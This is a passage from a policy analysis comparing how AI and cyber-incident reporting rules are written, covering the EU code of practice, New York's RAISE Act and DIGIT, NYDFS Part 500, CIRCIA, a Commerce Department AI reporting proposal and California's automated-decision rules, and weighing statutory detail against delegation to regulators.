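The Commission still has some power to impose binding detail. Article 56(9), which the Omnibus didn't amend, lets it set common rules by implementing act if it finds a code inadequate. It could use this power to turn reporting deadlines into law, but it would first have to reject the code it has already endorsed.

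### Is the code a good way to write the rules?

The stronger argument for the code is the expertise behind it. The chairs of the safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and Matthias Samwald, who also works in the field. A legislature could hardly have written the chapter's instructions on model evaluation and risk analysis by itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The code is also somewhat flexible, since signatories must keep their own safety frameworks at least "state-of-the-art" and reassess them every year.

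The evidence is mixed on whether a voluntary code is quicker than legislation. The chairs finished the code about nine months after the Commission appointed them, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But the code was due in May 2025 and arrived on 10 July, less than a month before the duties applied, and IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* noted that the guidelines were still missing. Legislation can be just as quick when governments are in a hurry. The Omnibus, a full amendment of the Act, took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force. That was unusually fast, because legislators had an August deadline, and the original Act took more than three years.

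Both companies and people who want stricter rules can object to the code's legal status. Companies can complain that the code sets the practical standard for everyone, including those who refused to sign, even though no elected body had a chance to reject it. For example, Parliament can veto a change to the 10^25 threshold but not the code's five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack. People who want stricter rules can complain that a company may leave the code whenever it likes, and that breaking a commitment carries no penalty of its own. Both complaints are fair, but the first would be weaker if the Commission had submitted the code to the national committee for approval while it still could.

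Critics also worry about industry influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that workshops reserved for model providers gave large AI companies better access to the chairs than civil society had. The Commission has been open about the companies' role. ASIS International reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, promoted the finished code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".

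It is harder to tell how much this influence changed the text. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, the measurable targets that would have made it easier to show that a company had fallen short. The draft presented this as part of a rewrite that sharpened the reporting commitments, and nothing in it shows that companies demanded the change. In other places the code is stricter than the industry might have liked. Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them, and must report cyberattacks that the AI Act's definition leaves out. But because the code is voluntary, it had to be something that most of the large companies would sign.

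## What happened when other reporting laws were filled in by rule?

Regulators have had very different results when filling in reporting laws. DFS wrote a cybersecurity rule in under six months and later expanded it considerably. Congress set an October 2025 deadline for a federal rule on cyber incidents, but the agency responsible still hadn't published it in mid-November 2026. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on advanced AI models in 2024 but never adopted the rule, because a new president revoked the order behind it. California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decisions more than three years late, after narrowing them to exclude most of the businesses it had planned to cover.

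### DFS's cybersecurity regulation

The closest precedent for DIGIT is Part 500, a regulation from its own department, DFS. It requires banks, insurers and other companies that DFS licenses to run a cybersecurity programme, report on their compliance every year and notify DFS of serious incidents within 72 hours.

No statute required New York's DFS to write its cybersecurity rule. The proposed text, *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies*, cites only general sections of the Financial Services Law, the 2011 statute that created the department. DFS published its proposal in September 2016, and the rule took effect on 1 March 2017.

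DFS received more than 150 comments. According to NYDFS's *Assessment of Public Comments for New Part 500 to 23 NYCRR*, companies complained that the reporting duty would produce many reports of little value. They also thought 72 hours was too short, because they would still be investigating, and they worried about confidentiality. DFS kept the 72 hours but started the period only when a company determines that a reportable event has occurred. It limited the duty to events that a company must already report to another public or supervisory body and events reasonably likely to materially harm the company's operations. It also added a confidentiality section.

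Several commenters wanted DFS to issue guidance instead of a rule, or to wait for federal regulations. DFS refused because it considered the matter urgent. Federal bank regulators didn't adopt their own incident-notification rule until November 2021, so waiting for them would have delayed New York's rule by more than four years.

### How Part 500 grew

DFS began a much larger revision in July 2022. Gibson Dunn's *New York Department of Financial Services Finalizes Second Amendment to Cybersecurity Regulation* lists three drafts and two comment periods. DFS adopted the final version on 1 November 2023. Sullivan & Cromwell's *NYDFS Adopts Significant Amendments to Its Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) calls it the most significant expansion since 2017. DFS had formally proposed the revision on 9 November 2022, so it finished about a week before the proposal would have expired under New York's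 365-day limit.

NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500*, adopted in 2023, added several reporting duties. Companies must now report any ransomware deployed in a material part of their systems. A company that makes an extortion payment must tell NYDFS within 24 hours and, within 30 days, explain why the payment was necessary, what alternatives it considered and how it checked that the payment was lawful. The rule doesn't forbid these payments, but having to justify them may make companies think harder before paying.

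Other additions went beyond reporting. For example, the largest companies must conduct independent audits of their cybersecurity programmes, and nearly all companies must use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. DIGIT couldn't impose similar requirements under section 1429.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) urged DFS not to finalise the amendment without substantial changes. It predicted a very large number of trivial notices and asked for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that could show they had complied. It also wanted DFS to send useful warnings back to the companies that reported. DFS declined to add safe harbours, which it considered unnecessary. It was particularly worried that if it protected companies that admitted breaking the rule, many might file admissions just to avoid enforcement.

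Frankfurt Kurnit's *Updated Proposed Second Amendment to New York's Department of Financial Services* (2023) found that DFS had rejected most of the comments on its 2022 proposal. Even so, the notification duties became narrower as the drafts progressed:

| Question | November 2022 proposal | June 2023 revision | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company report whenever an intruder gains access to a privileged account? | Yes | Yes | Only if the incident meets another reporting test |
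| When must it answer DFS's questions? | Within 90 days of its notice | Promptly | Promptly |
| What must it update? | The information it provided | The information it provided | Material changes and information previously unavailable |

The Chamber asked DFS to limit the privileged-account test to incidents that caused material harm, and DFS removed the test altogether. The Chamber also complained that the duty to update had no clear end. DFS limited what companies must update but set no end date. The closing report in the illustrative rule given earlier would avoid this gap.

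Levine recounts in *Reading the Fine Print* that DFS refused to limit notices to incidents affecting New York residents, because a breach of any customer's data may reveal a weakness in the company. DFS also accepted that a first notice might contain little information.

### Guidance and penalties under Part 500

DFS has used FAQs to explain the rule between amendments. In January 2022 it published an answer requiring companies to report a supplier's breach themselves, even if the supplier had offered to notify DFS for them. Troutman Pepper's *New NY DFS Cyber Reg FAQs* (2022) called this position novel. The 2023 amendment added incidents at suppliers to the notification duty, which gave DFS a firmer basis for part of what it had first announced in guidance.

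Answers of this kind can change quickly. DFS published six on multi-factor authentication in December 2025 and had revised two of them by late February 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Releases and Revises Comprehensive Multi-Factor Authentication FAQs* (2026). One revision clarified that some login methods could count towards compliance if companies combined them with other controls. A correction by rule would have taken months, but even this revision may have come too late for a company that had already replaced its login system because of the first version.

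General wording can reduce the need to amend a rule. Part 500 requires a company to update its risk assessment whenever new technology materially changes its cyber risk. DFS has told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful AI models can be such a change, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

DFS enforces the reporting deadline. Delta Dental learned of an intrusion in June 2023 and determined in July that it affected consumer data, but didn't notify DFS until 15 December. In April 2026 it agreed to pay $2.25 million over this delay and other failings (Hunton, *Delta Dental Agrees to $2.25 Million Settlement with NYDFS*, 2026). Healthplex, a dental benefits company, paid $2 million in 2025 after a delay of more than four months (National Law Review). In November 2026 Rocket Mortgage and Nationstar Mortgage agreed to pay $6.75 million over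 allegations that included late reporting (Appel, *Rocket Mortgage pays $6.75M to NYDFS over alleged cybersecurity lapses*, 2026).

Reporting on time doesn't protect a company from penalties for other failings. A money transmitter promptly reported a ransomware attack in September 2022. DFS then investigated the company's security, found its risk assessment and software-update policies inadequate, and in August 2026 secured a $250,000 settlement, according to National Law Review's *NYDFS Secures $250,000 Cybersecurity Settlement with Money Transmitter*. The penalty was small partly because the company had cooperated. The case helps explain why companies want a safe harbour, since an honest report can lead to an investigation of other failings.

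The largest of these penalties was mainly for weak controls rather than late notices. Wiley's *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard* describes a combined $19 million from eight car insurers after intruders obtained drivers' personal data through their online quotation tools.

These cases ended in settlements, so they didn't lead to a court ruling on whether DFS had the power to make the rule. They also involved companies under Part 500, which DFS licenses and whose records it can examine. DFS doesn't have that relationship with AI developers.

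Some evidence suggests that other regulators found the rule useful. NYDFS claimed in a 2024 presentation, *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation*, that Part 500 had become a model for federal rules and for model laws that other states could adopt. This is the agency's account of its own success, and the fact that others copied the rule doesn't show that it reduced the number of breaches.

### The federal cyber incident law

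Congress gave clearer instructions in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. It requires companies in sectors such as energy, health care and finance to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

Congress fixed those two periods but left CISA to define by rule which companies must report. CISA has to consider how much damage a disruption would do, how likely attackers are to target the company and whether an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure. It also has to define a reportable incident and specify the contents of a report. Mandatory reporting doesn't begin until CISA's final rule takes effect.

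CISA had two years to publish a proposal and another 18 months to finish the rule. It released the proposal on 27 March 2024, slightly late, and published it formally on 4 April. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). In 16 sectors, the proposal covered most organisations too large to count as small businesses, plus some smaller ones, such as certain hospitals and defence contractors. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) reports that covered organisations would also have to keep records of reported incidents for two years.

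Many commenters asked CISA to cover fewer organisations, reduce the burden, define key terms more clearly and align the rule with other federal reporting duties, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* (2026). The last request was reasonable, because about 72,000 of the covered organisations were defence contractors and subcontractors that already reported cyber incidents to the Defense Department. Members of Congress also worried that the proposal was too broad, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

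CISA then missed one deadline after another:

- It failed to finish the rule by October 2025, as the statute required, and set itself a target of May 2026.
- In February 2026 it announced public meetings on how to narrow the proposal and reduce its burden. Mondaq's *CISA Announces Town Halls Seeking Input On CIRCIA Implementation* (2026) notes that it did this without reopening the formal comment period.
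- A lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding delayed the meetings until June, when more than 1,200 people took part, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).
- It missed a new target of September and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October.

The review was still pending on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Congress had passed CIRCIA four years and eight months earlier, but no company had yet been required to file a report under it. CISA improved its existing form on 9 November, but using the form is voluntary for most companies outside government. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for the rule to take effect.

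The extra time may produce a better rule. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule around existing requirements. The law also lets a company avoid a duplicate report if it has given substantially similar information to another federal agency that has an agreement to share it with CISA. But CISA has to arrange those agreements as well as write the rule.

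DIGIT has a much easier task, because it would write rules for a handful of large developers. Delay would also do less harm in New York, where the 72-hour reporting duty doesn't depend on a rule.

### The Commerce Department's proposal for AI developers

The federal government has tried to collect regular reports from AI developers before. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require information from companies developing powerful AI models. Congress had not passed a law on the subject, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. That Act lets the president require companies to provide information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The department had long used this power to survey particular industries.

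The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024. A company would have had to report if it was carrying out either of these activities, or planned to within six months:

- training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, the same number that the three US state laws use;
- acquiring or building a very large computing cluster, with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second and fast connections between its machines.

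Each company would have notified the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's training activities, how it protected model weights from theft, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected no more than about 15 companies to meet the thresholds at first.

This went further than the RAISE Act in some ways. The bureau could have asked for test results, not just summaries of assessments, and for information about models a company had not yet begun to train. The answers would have been confidential, which would have weakened any compelled-speech objection.

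Critics mainly attacked its legal basis. A House subcommittee had already held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI" in March 2024. Opponents argued that Congress had meant the Act to help the government obtain supplies for national defence, and that the president was using it to regulate a commercial technology. The department could answer that the Act expressly allows it to require reports and that the armed forces were likely to depend on advanced AI. That is a fair argument for an occasional survey but a less convincing one for permanent quarterly reporting about safety, though the Act doesn't expressly limit how often the government may ask.

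The department never adopted the rule, and no court settled the question. Comments on the rule closed on 11 October 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review the actions taken under the order and to suspend or rescind those that conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to AI development.

The Defense Production Act didn't change, so the department could in theory have continued. But it no longer had the president's instruction to act, and the new administration opposed the policy. DIGIT is more secure because its power comes from a statute about AI, which a new governor can't revoke by order. A governor who disliked DIGIT's rules could still discourage the office from proposing more.

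### California's rules on automated decisions

California voters approved a privacy law, Proposition 24, in November 2020. It created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to write rules giving people access and opt-out rights when businesses use "automated decisionmaking technology". The rules also had to make businesses give people meaningful information about the logic behind a decision. The law didn't define the technology, so the agency had to decide how much software its rules would cover. Its deadline for final rules was 1 July 2022.

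The agency didn't formally propose these rules until 22 November 2024, as part of a package that also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. The board had voted 4–1 to proceed. Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, voted against because he thought the proposal was too broad.

The main dispute was about software that helps people make decisions. The proposal covered any technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision. If a manager relied heavily on a program's scores to choose whom to interview, the employer would have had to notify applicants and generally let them opt out. The proposal also covered some targeted advertising, the monitoring of people at work or in public places, and the use of personal data to train certain AI systems.

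Business groups objected to the cost and argued that the agency was regulating AI in general, which was the legislature's job. Some legislators agreed, and in April 2025 Governor Newsom urged the agency to narrow the rules. Unions and consumer groups wanted it to keep the broader protections, since people may have little chance of noticing that software has influenced a decision about them.

The agency published a much narrower version in May 2025. The rules on automated decisions now apply only when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about employment, housing, lending or health care. The employer in the example would fall outside those rules if the manager understood the scores, considered them with other relevant information and had authority to reach a different decision. The agency also removed targeted advertising and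 AI training from this part of the package.

The estimated cost fell when the agency narrowed the rules. The agency had estimated that the whole original package would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year. Its staff put the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules at $834 million in their original form and $143 million in the narrower version. They also estimated that about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply, so most of the saving seems to have come from exempting businesses. The estimates don't measure what consumers lost from these exemptions.

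The board adopted the package in July 2025. California's Office of Administrative Law, which checks whether agencies have authority for their regulations and have written them clearly, approved it on 23 September. The package took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the automated-decision rules. From then, they must tell people before using the technology, generally offer an opt-out, and explain on request how the technology reached a decision. A business often does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can change the decision.

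The agency's delay also led to a lawsuit over an earlier set of privacy regulations, which it had finished in March 2023. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that businesses should have a full year to prepare, because Proposition 24 had left a year between the deadline for final rules and the start of enforcement. A trial judge agreed, but an appeals court reversed the decision in February 2024, ruling that the agency's lateness did not entitle businesses to an extra year.

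### The four cases compared

The measured length of a rulemaking depends heavily on the starting point. California's took almost five years from the vote but only ten months from the formal proposal.

| Case | Elapsed time | Duties added or proposed | Legal outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFS's Part 500 | Under 6 months from proposal to effect; 12 months for the 2023 amendment | 72-hour notices and security duties, then updates, payment reports and audits | In force and enforced through settlements |
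| CIRCIA | 56 months since the statute, unfinished | Who must report, which incidents count and what reports contain | Final rule under White House review on 11 November |
| Commerce proposal | 15 months from Biden's order to its revocation | Quarterly notices and answers to questions about AI development | Never adopted, with its legal basis untested |
| California's automated-decision rules | 58 months from the vote to approval; 10 months from the proposal | Notices, opt-outs and explanations | In effect, with compliance due from January 2027 |

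Part 500 is the only one of these cases in which a regulator substantially added to a reporting rule already in force. It is relevant to DIGIT, which is part of the same department, but DFS made those additions using much broader powers over companies it already licensed. In both rulemakings that reached a final rule, the regulator narrowed some proposed duties in response to comments. A DIGIT rule may likewise change between its first draft and its adoption.

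CISA and the California agency both missed statutory deadlines, but this doesn't show that regulators usually do. DFS and the Commerce Department had no statutory deadlines for their rules. Even if all four had faced deadlines and been chosen at random, two late rules out of four would be consistent with a true rate of lateness anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent (95 percent confidence interval).

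These cases are also not a random sample. This section includes Part 500 because DFS wrote it, and the Commerce proposal because it concerned frontier AI. CIRCIA is prominent partly because it is so late, while a minor reporting rule finished on time attracts little attention. The cases also differ in ways that affect how quickly an agency can finish a rule, including the number of companies covered, the political opposition and whether the agency already knew the industry.

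To calculate a reliable success rate, researchers would need a list of every reporting law that delegated rulemaking over a given period, including those whose agencies never proposed a rule. They would also have to define success. California's rules are a success if the test is adoption, but a supporter of the 2024 proposal might count them as a failure.

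## Should the detail be fixed in the statute or left to the regulator?

Reporting deadlines belong in the statute, but the regulator is better placed to decide which unfamiliar AI failures companies should report. The computing threshold is a harder case, because it can go out of date within a few years but also determines which companies the law covers. Most arguments for statutory detail or for delegation are strong for only some provisions, although people usually argue as if one answer had to fit a whole law.

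### The case for statutory detail

A company should be able to find out its duties before it acts. Training and testing a frontier model can take many months, so a developer that starts in early 2027 may release the model under rules that DIGIT hasn't yet proposed. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for New York's technology companies, welcomed the law's alignment with California's as a step towards "clearer expectations".

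A published rule gives notice just as a statute does, and usually has room for more detail. Statutes aren't always stable either. New York replaced the whole text of the RAISE Act about nine months after passing it. But an open-ended power like section 1429 adds uncertainty about future duties. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter on how to regulate frontier AI, assumes that developers can cope with such uncertainty because they are few and very rich. That assumption is less convincing for small frontier developers, though they don't face the main fines.

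The democratic argument for fixing the detail in the statute is that voters can remove legislators but not DIGIT's staff. Defenders of delegation answer that the legislature chose to hand over the power and can take it back. They can also point out that the public gets a better chance to object to a rule, because DIGIT would have to take comments on a draft and answer them, whereas Hochul and a few lawmakers negotiated the final RAISE Act among themselves. Taking the power back can be hard, however, because the governor controls DFS and can veto a bill that overturns its rule. The legislature might then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.

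Supporters of statutory detail also worry about capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. DIGIT will deal repeatedly with a few developers that know much more about their models than it does. A new governor could also change DIGIT's priorities, much as a new president ended the Commerce Department's plan for quarterly AI reports. A duty in a statute stays in force under a new governor unless both houses agree to repeal it.

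But companies lobby legislatures too. Before Hochul signed the bill, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that insiders feared industry pressure would weaken it, and that the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models might be cut. The amendment did remove the ban. This doesn't prove that lobbying was the reason, but it shows that a duty can be removed even after both houses have voted for it. Legislators also make convenient exceptions. In R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), several trade groups opposed the bill and asked why it exempted the state-backed Empire AI project if models were inherently dangerous. And a new governor couldn't simply delete a DIGIT rule, because repealing a rule takes the same procedure as making one.

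The last premise is that statutes keep the states consistent. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* already describes the Act as "another unique state standard", and each new DIGIT rule could widen the gap. But the legislatures created the largest existing difference by setting incident-reporting deadlines of 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* suggests that companies may design their procedures around New York's shorter deadline, which would satisfy both states.

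Regulators could in principle coordinate more easily than legislatures, for example by agreeing on a common form. But California and Illinois would need new statutes to match a New York rule on post-incident reports, so for now such a rule would make the states less consistent.

### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation usually start with the speed of technical change. A statute that describes today's models in detail may be out of date in two years. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* asks whether even regulators can keep up with models that change every month.

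This is a good argument for delegating technical details, such as the test conditions that developers must describe in their reports, but not for delegating everything. The RAISE Act's casualty threshold of more than 50 people, for instance, will mean the same thing no matter how developers build their models.

A related argument is that legislatures are slow even when they know a law needs fixing. New York's regular legislative session usually ends in June, so if a gap appears in July, the month Hugging Face was attacked, legislators may not deal with it until January.

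Delegating the detail to a regulator doesn't guarantee speed. CISA's rule on cyber incidents is still unfinished, and the disputed DIGIT rule in the earlier timetable took effect almost seven months after it was proposed. Illinois, by contrast, passed SB 315 less than three weeks after its Senate sponsor filed the first floor amendment. Neither figure includes preparation time.

Legal scholars have blamed slow rulemaking on procedure. They argue that hearings, impact statements and lawsuits make agencies reluctant to act, a problem they call "ossification". Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this claim against several decades of federal rules in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) and found little evidence that procedure had seriously slowed agencies down. If they are right, DIGIT's pace will depend more on its staff and on political support than on the 60-day comment period.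 Their evidence is limited because finished rules don't show how many others an agency never attempted, and New York's procedure differs from the federal one.

A regulator can also learn from incident reports that legislators never see. DIGIT will read developers' confidential reports in full, while legislators will get only an anonymised annual summary. If three developers reported the same kind of monitoring failure within a few months, DIGIT would be the only public body in New York sure to know about it.

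Two things weaken this argument. Companies don't have to report events that fall outside the current definition, so DIGIT learns least about the events that would justify widening it. DIGIT might also write a permanent rule in response to one dramatic case that never happens again.

The most familiar argument for delegation is that regulators have expertise, and DFS has some. Davis Wright Tremaine points to DFS's long record in cybersecurity regulation and suggests that it may seek a similar leading role in AI. But DIGIT is new, and Schuett and colleagues think that most of the relevant knowledge is inside the AI companies. They expect regulators to be better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed ones. Expertise is therefore a stronger argument for letting DIGIT decide what information it needs to judge those practices than for letting it prescribe them, which section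 1429 doesn't allow anyway.

### When is it worth settling detail in advance?

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of two kinds of law. In his terms, the content of a rule is settled before people act, as with a speed limit, while the content of a standard is settled afterwards, as when a court decides whether someone drove "reasonably". Rules usually cost more to create because someone has to work out the right answer in advance, but standards usually cost more to use because companies have to guess what they mean and courts have to decide each case.

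Settling a detail in advance is worthwhile if enough cases will arise before the detail goes out of date. To use invented figures, suppose that studying, drafting and consulting on a requirement costs $600,000. Applying the finished requirement costs the company and the state $10,000 per case, while arguing over a vague one costs them $60,000. The finished requirement then saves $50,000 per case and pays for itself after 12 cases.

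| | Filing date for quarterly summaries | Definition of an unfamiliar kind of incident |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per year | 20 (five developers, four times a year) | 3 |
| Years before the text needs rewriting | 5 | 2 |
| Total cases | 100 | 6 |
| Total saving | $5 million | $300,000 |
| Cost of settling the detail | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Net result | $4.4 million gained | $300,000 lost |

Legal costs are only part of the comparison. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can cheaply find out what that is. If a clear definition led one company to report a dangerous flaw that it would otherwise have claimed was not covered, and the report prevented a serious accident elsewhere, the benefit could far exceed $300,000. But if the definition is clear and wrong, companies will follow it and miss the events that matter.

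Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a very simple rule, so it is bound to include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A regulator could instead publish a formula that combined computing power, test results and the number of users. Companies would still know the formula in advance, and it might identify dangerous models more accurately, but it would be harder for them to apply.

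Kaplow's analysis is about when the detail is settled, regardless of who settles it. A statutory deadline and a deadline in a DIGIT regulation are both rules in his sense. Companies that want certainty can therefore use Kaplow to argue against vagueness, but he gives them no particular reason to prefer a statute to a regulation.

### Rules and principles for frontier AI

Schuett and colleagues separate how specific a requirement should be from who should write the detail. They base the first choice on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether companies' interests match the public's. For the second, they compare legislators, regulators and standard-setting bodies on their expertise and incentives, how easily each can update its text, and whether each can supervise the bodies below it.

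They applied these questions to nine safety practices and concluded that most requirements should stay fairly general for now. In testing for dangerous capabilities, for example, the best way to bring out what a model can do varies from model to model, and the developer's own staff usually know it best. A detailed testing procedure in a statute, or even in a regulation, could soon be obsolete.

Reporting is one of the exceptions. Schuett and colleagues think reporting requirements "should likely be quite specific", because regulators already have a reasonable idea of what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. They also think regulators can write these requirements themselves, since collecting information is ordinary regulatory work. Their argument is probably the best scholarly support for section 1429, which covers only reporting and publication.

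The three state laws partly follow the chapter's advice. They let each large developer design its own framework but specify what an incident report must contain. The chapter's flexible approach, however, includes close supervision by regulators who can correct inadequate practices. DIGIT can read a framework and ask questions about it, but it cannot order a company to improve a weak one.

The chapter argues from earlier work on regulation and does not measure how different approaches performed. It lists seven assumptions and accepts that stricter rules might be better if some are false. One assumption is that many safety practices are still immature, which was easier to say in July 2024, before the EU's code of practice existed. Law also does not always become more specific as knowledge improves. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for reactors and moved towards broader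 principles from the 1990s, because the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents.

### What companies and legislators have asked for

Companies and trade groups have said much more about whether states should regulate AI, and how uniformly, than about who should write the detail. In a May 2025 letter, trade groups called the RAISE bill "a significant expansion of regulatory oversight" with uncertain benefits and clear costs. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* names NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and TechFreedom among the signatories. Their objection would apply to a detailed statute as much as to a delegated power.

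In Illinois, by contrast, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that the law left too much open. It objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or "clear regulatory guardrails", according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the audits. That addresses who would do the audits but not which standards they should apply. A regulator with rulemaking power could have supplied those standards, although TechNet didn't ask for one.

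The leading developers have been more supportive of these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill throughout, and Anthropic praised its "enforceable accountability". Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53, whose requirements largely matched what it already did. According to Brookings, OpenAI and Google didn't oppose SB 53 but wanted federal law to prevent a patchwork of state rules. A company can support duties it already performs without supporting a regulator's power to add new ones, so these endorsements are weak evidence of the developers' views on section 1429.

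Politicians haven't taken consistent sides either. Hochul complained about a lack of specificity, then signed a general rulemaking clause. Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois bill's Senate sponsor, warned against repeating the minimal regulation of social media, yet the Act gives the state's agency no general power to make rules.

### Three provisions, three answers

Schuett and colleagues ask questions about who should write the detail, and the answers differ for a computing threshold, an incident definition and a reporting deadline.

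| Question | Computing threshold | Incident definition | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon might it go out of date? | Within a few years | Whenever an unfamiliar failure occurs | Slowly, if at all |
| Who has the best information? | Developers and technical researchers | Developers, then the regulator that reads their reports | Anyone who has studied other reporting laws |
| What could a company gain by influencing it? | Escape from the whole law | Fewer embarrassing reports | More time |
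| Can legislators check the regulator's choice? | Yes, because it is one number | Only partly, because reports are confidential | Yes |

The threshold has to be a number that companies know in advance. If a law covered "models at the frontier", a developer would have to guess before every large training run whether it applied. But a fixed number can stop covering dangerous models as methods improve. Suppose developers halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2027 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2029, half the present threshold, and its developer could release an equally dangerous model without being covered by the law. Critics cited by Brookings also worry that companies will keep their models just below the threshold.

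These are good reasons to update the threshold, but changing it also changes which companies face fines of up to $3 million. The legislature should therefore set the threshold and let the regulator adjust it only within narrow limits. A new threshold should apply only to training runs that start after a notice period, so that no company becomes covered partway through a run.

The case for delegation is stronger for incidents. Legislators can't list failures that nobody has seen yet, and they won't read the confidential reports that reveal new ones. A vague definition would be worse, because a company has only 72 hours to decide whether to report and a strong incentive to read the definition narrowly.

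A sensible division would keep the most serious incidents, with their short deadline and heavy fines, in the statute. The regulator could then add a second list of lesser events, such as harmless unauthorised access to outside computers, with more time to report them. If the regulator chose these events badly, companies would file some useless reports, which is a much smaller mistake than applying the law to the wrong companies.

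Setting the deadline takes little technical knowledge, and legislators can decide how much the state values an early warning over a complete report. The deadline also needs little updating. DFS greatly expanded its cybersecurity regulation between 2017 and 2023 but kept the 72-hour limit. If three days turns out to be too short for a useful account, requiring a follow-up report is better than extending the deadline. The regulator can still explain when the 72 hours begin and set minor dates, such as when quarterly summaries are due.

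### Designs in between

A legislature can give the regulator a limited power to update the law. For example, it could let DIGIT move the computing threshold anywhere between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations and reserve larger changes for itself. The EU gave the Commission a similar power, without numerical limits but with a veto for Parliament and the Council. Within numerical limits, the regulator can correct moderate errors quickly but can't transform the law's reach. The limits don't help if computing power stops being a useful measure of danger. They could also prove too narrow, since in the example of yearly halving DIGIT would reach its lower limit by 2029.

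Mandatory consultation addresses gaps in a regulator's knowledge. New York's procedure already requires DIGIT to take comments, but the legislature could also require it to consult independent scientists and the agencies in California and Illinois. This would help prevent technical mistakes and inconsistency between states. It wouldn't do much to prevent regulatory capture, because the companies with the most to lose can also afford to prepare the longest and best-informed comments.

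An expiry date means the regulator has to review a rule to keep it. If a rule on near misses lapsed after four years unless DIGIT readopted it, companies wouldn't have to keep filing reports that nobody found useful. But a good rule could also lapse because the office was busy. A governor who disliked the rule could end it by doing nothing, whereas repealing it would require a public proposal and answers to objections.

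Phasing in a duty gives companies time to prepare. Illinois lawmakers moved their bill's effective date from 2027 to 2028 during the debate, Capitol News Illinois reported, and the final Act applies the later date to frameworks and audits. Auditors can use the extra year to hire people and develop methods, but someone still has to write the missing audit standards.

A safe harbour gives companies certainty about one way of complying. The RAISE Act's provision on system cards is a small safe harbour, and DIGIT could add another by treating any post-incident report that follows a published format as complete. Companies could still choose a different format. Many would probably do only what the safe harbour required, so a weak one could lower the quality of many reports.

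Finally, the regulator can recommend changes and leave the decision to the legislature, as all three states provide. This keeps elected politicians in charge of the law's scope, but it barely shortens the delay. If DIGIT discovered a gap in the incident definition in February 2027, its first annual report would be due eleven months later, and a bill would still have to pass. Legislators could also ignore the recommendation. The Act could require a public hearing on each recommendation within 60 days, which would make it harder to ignore one quietly, though legislators still wouldn't have to vote on it.
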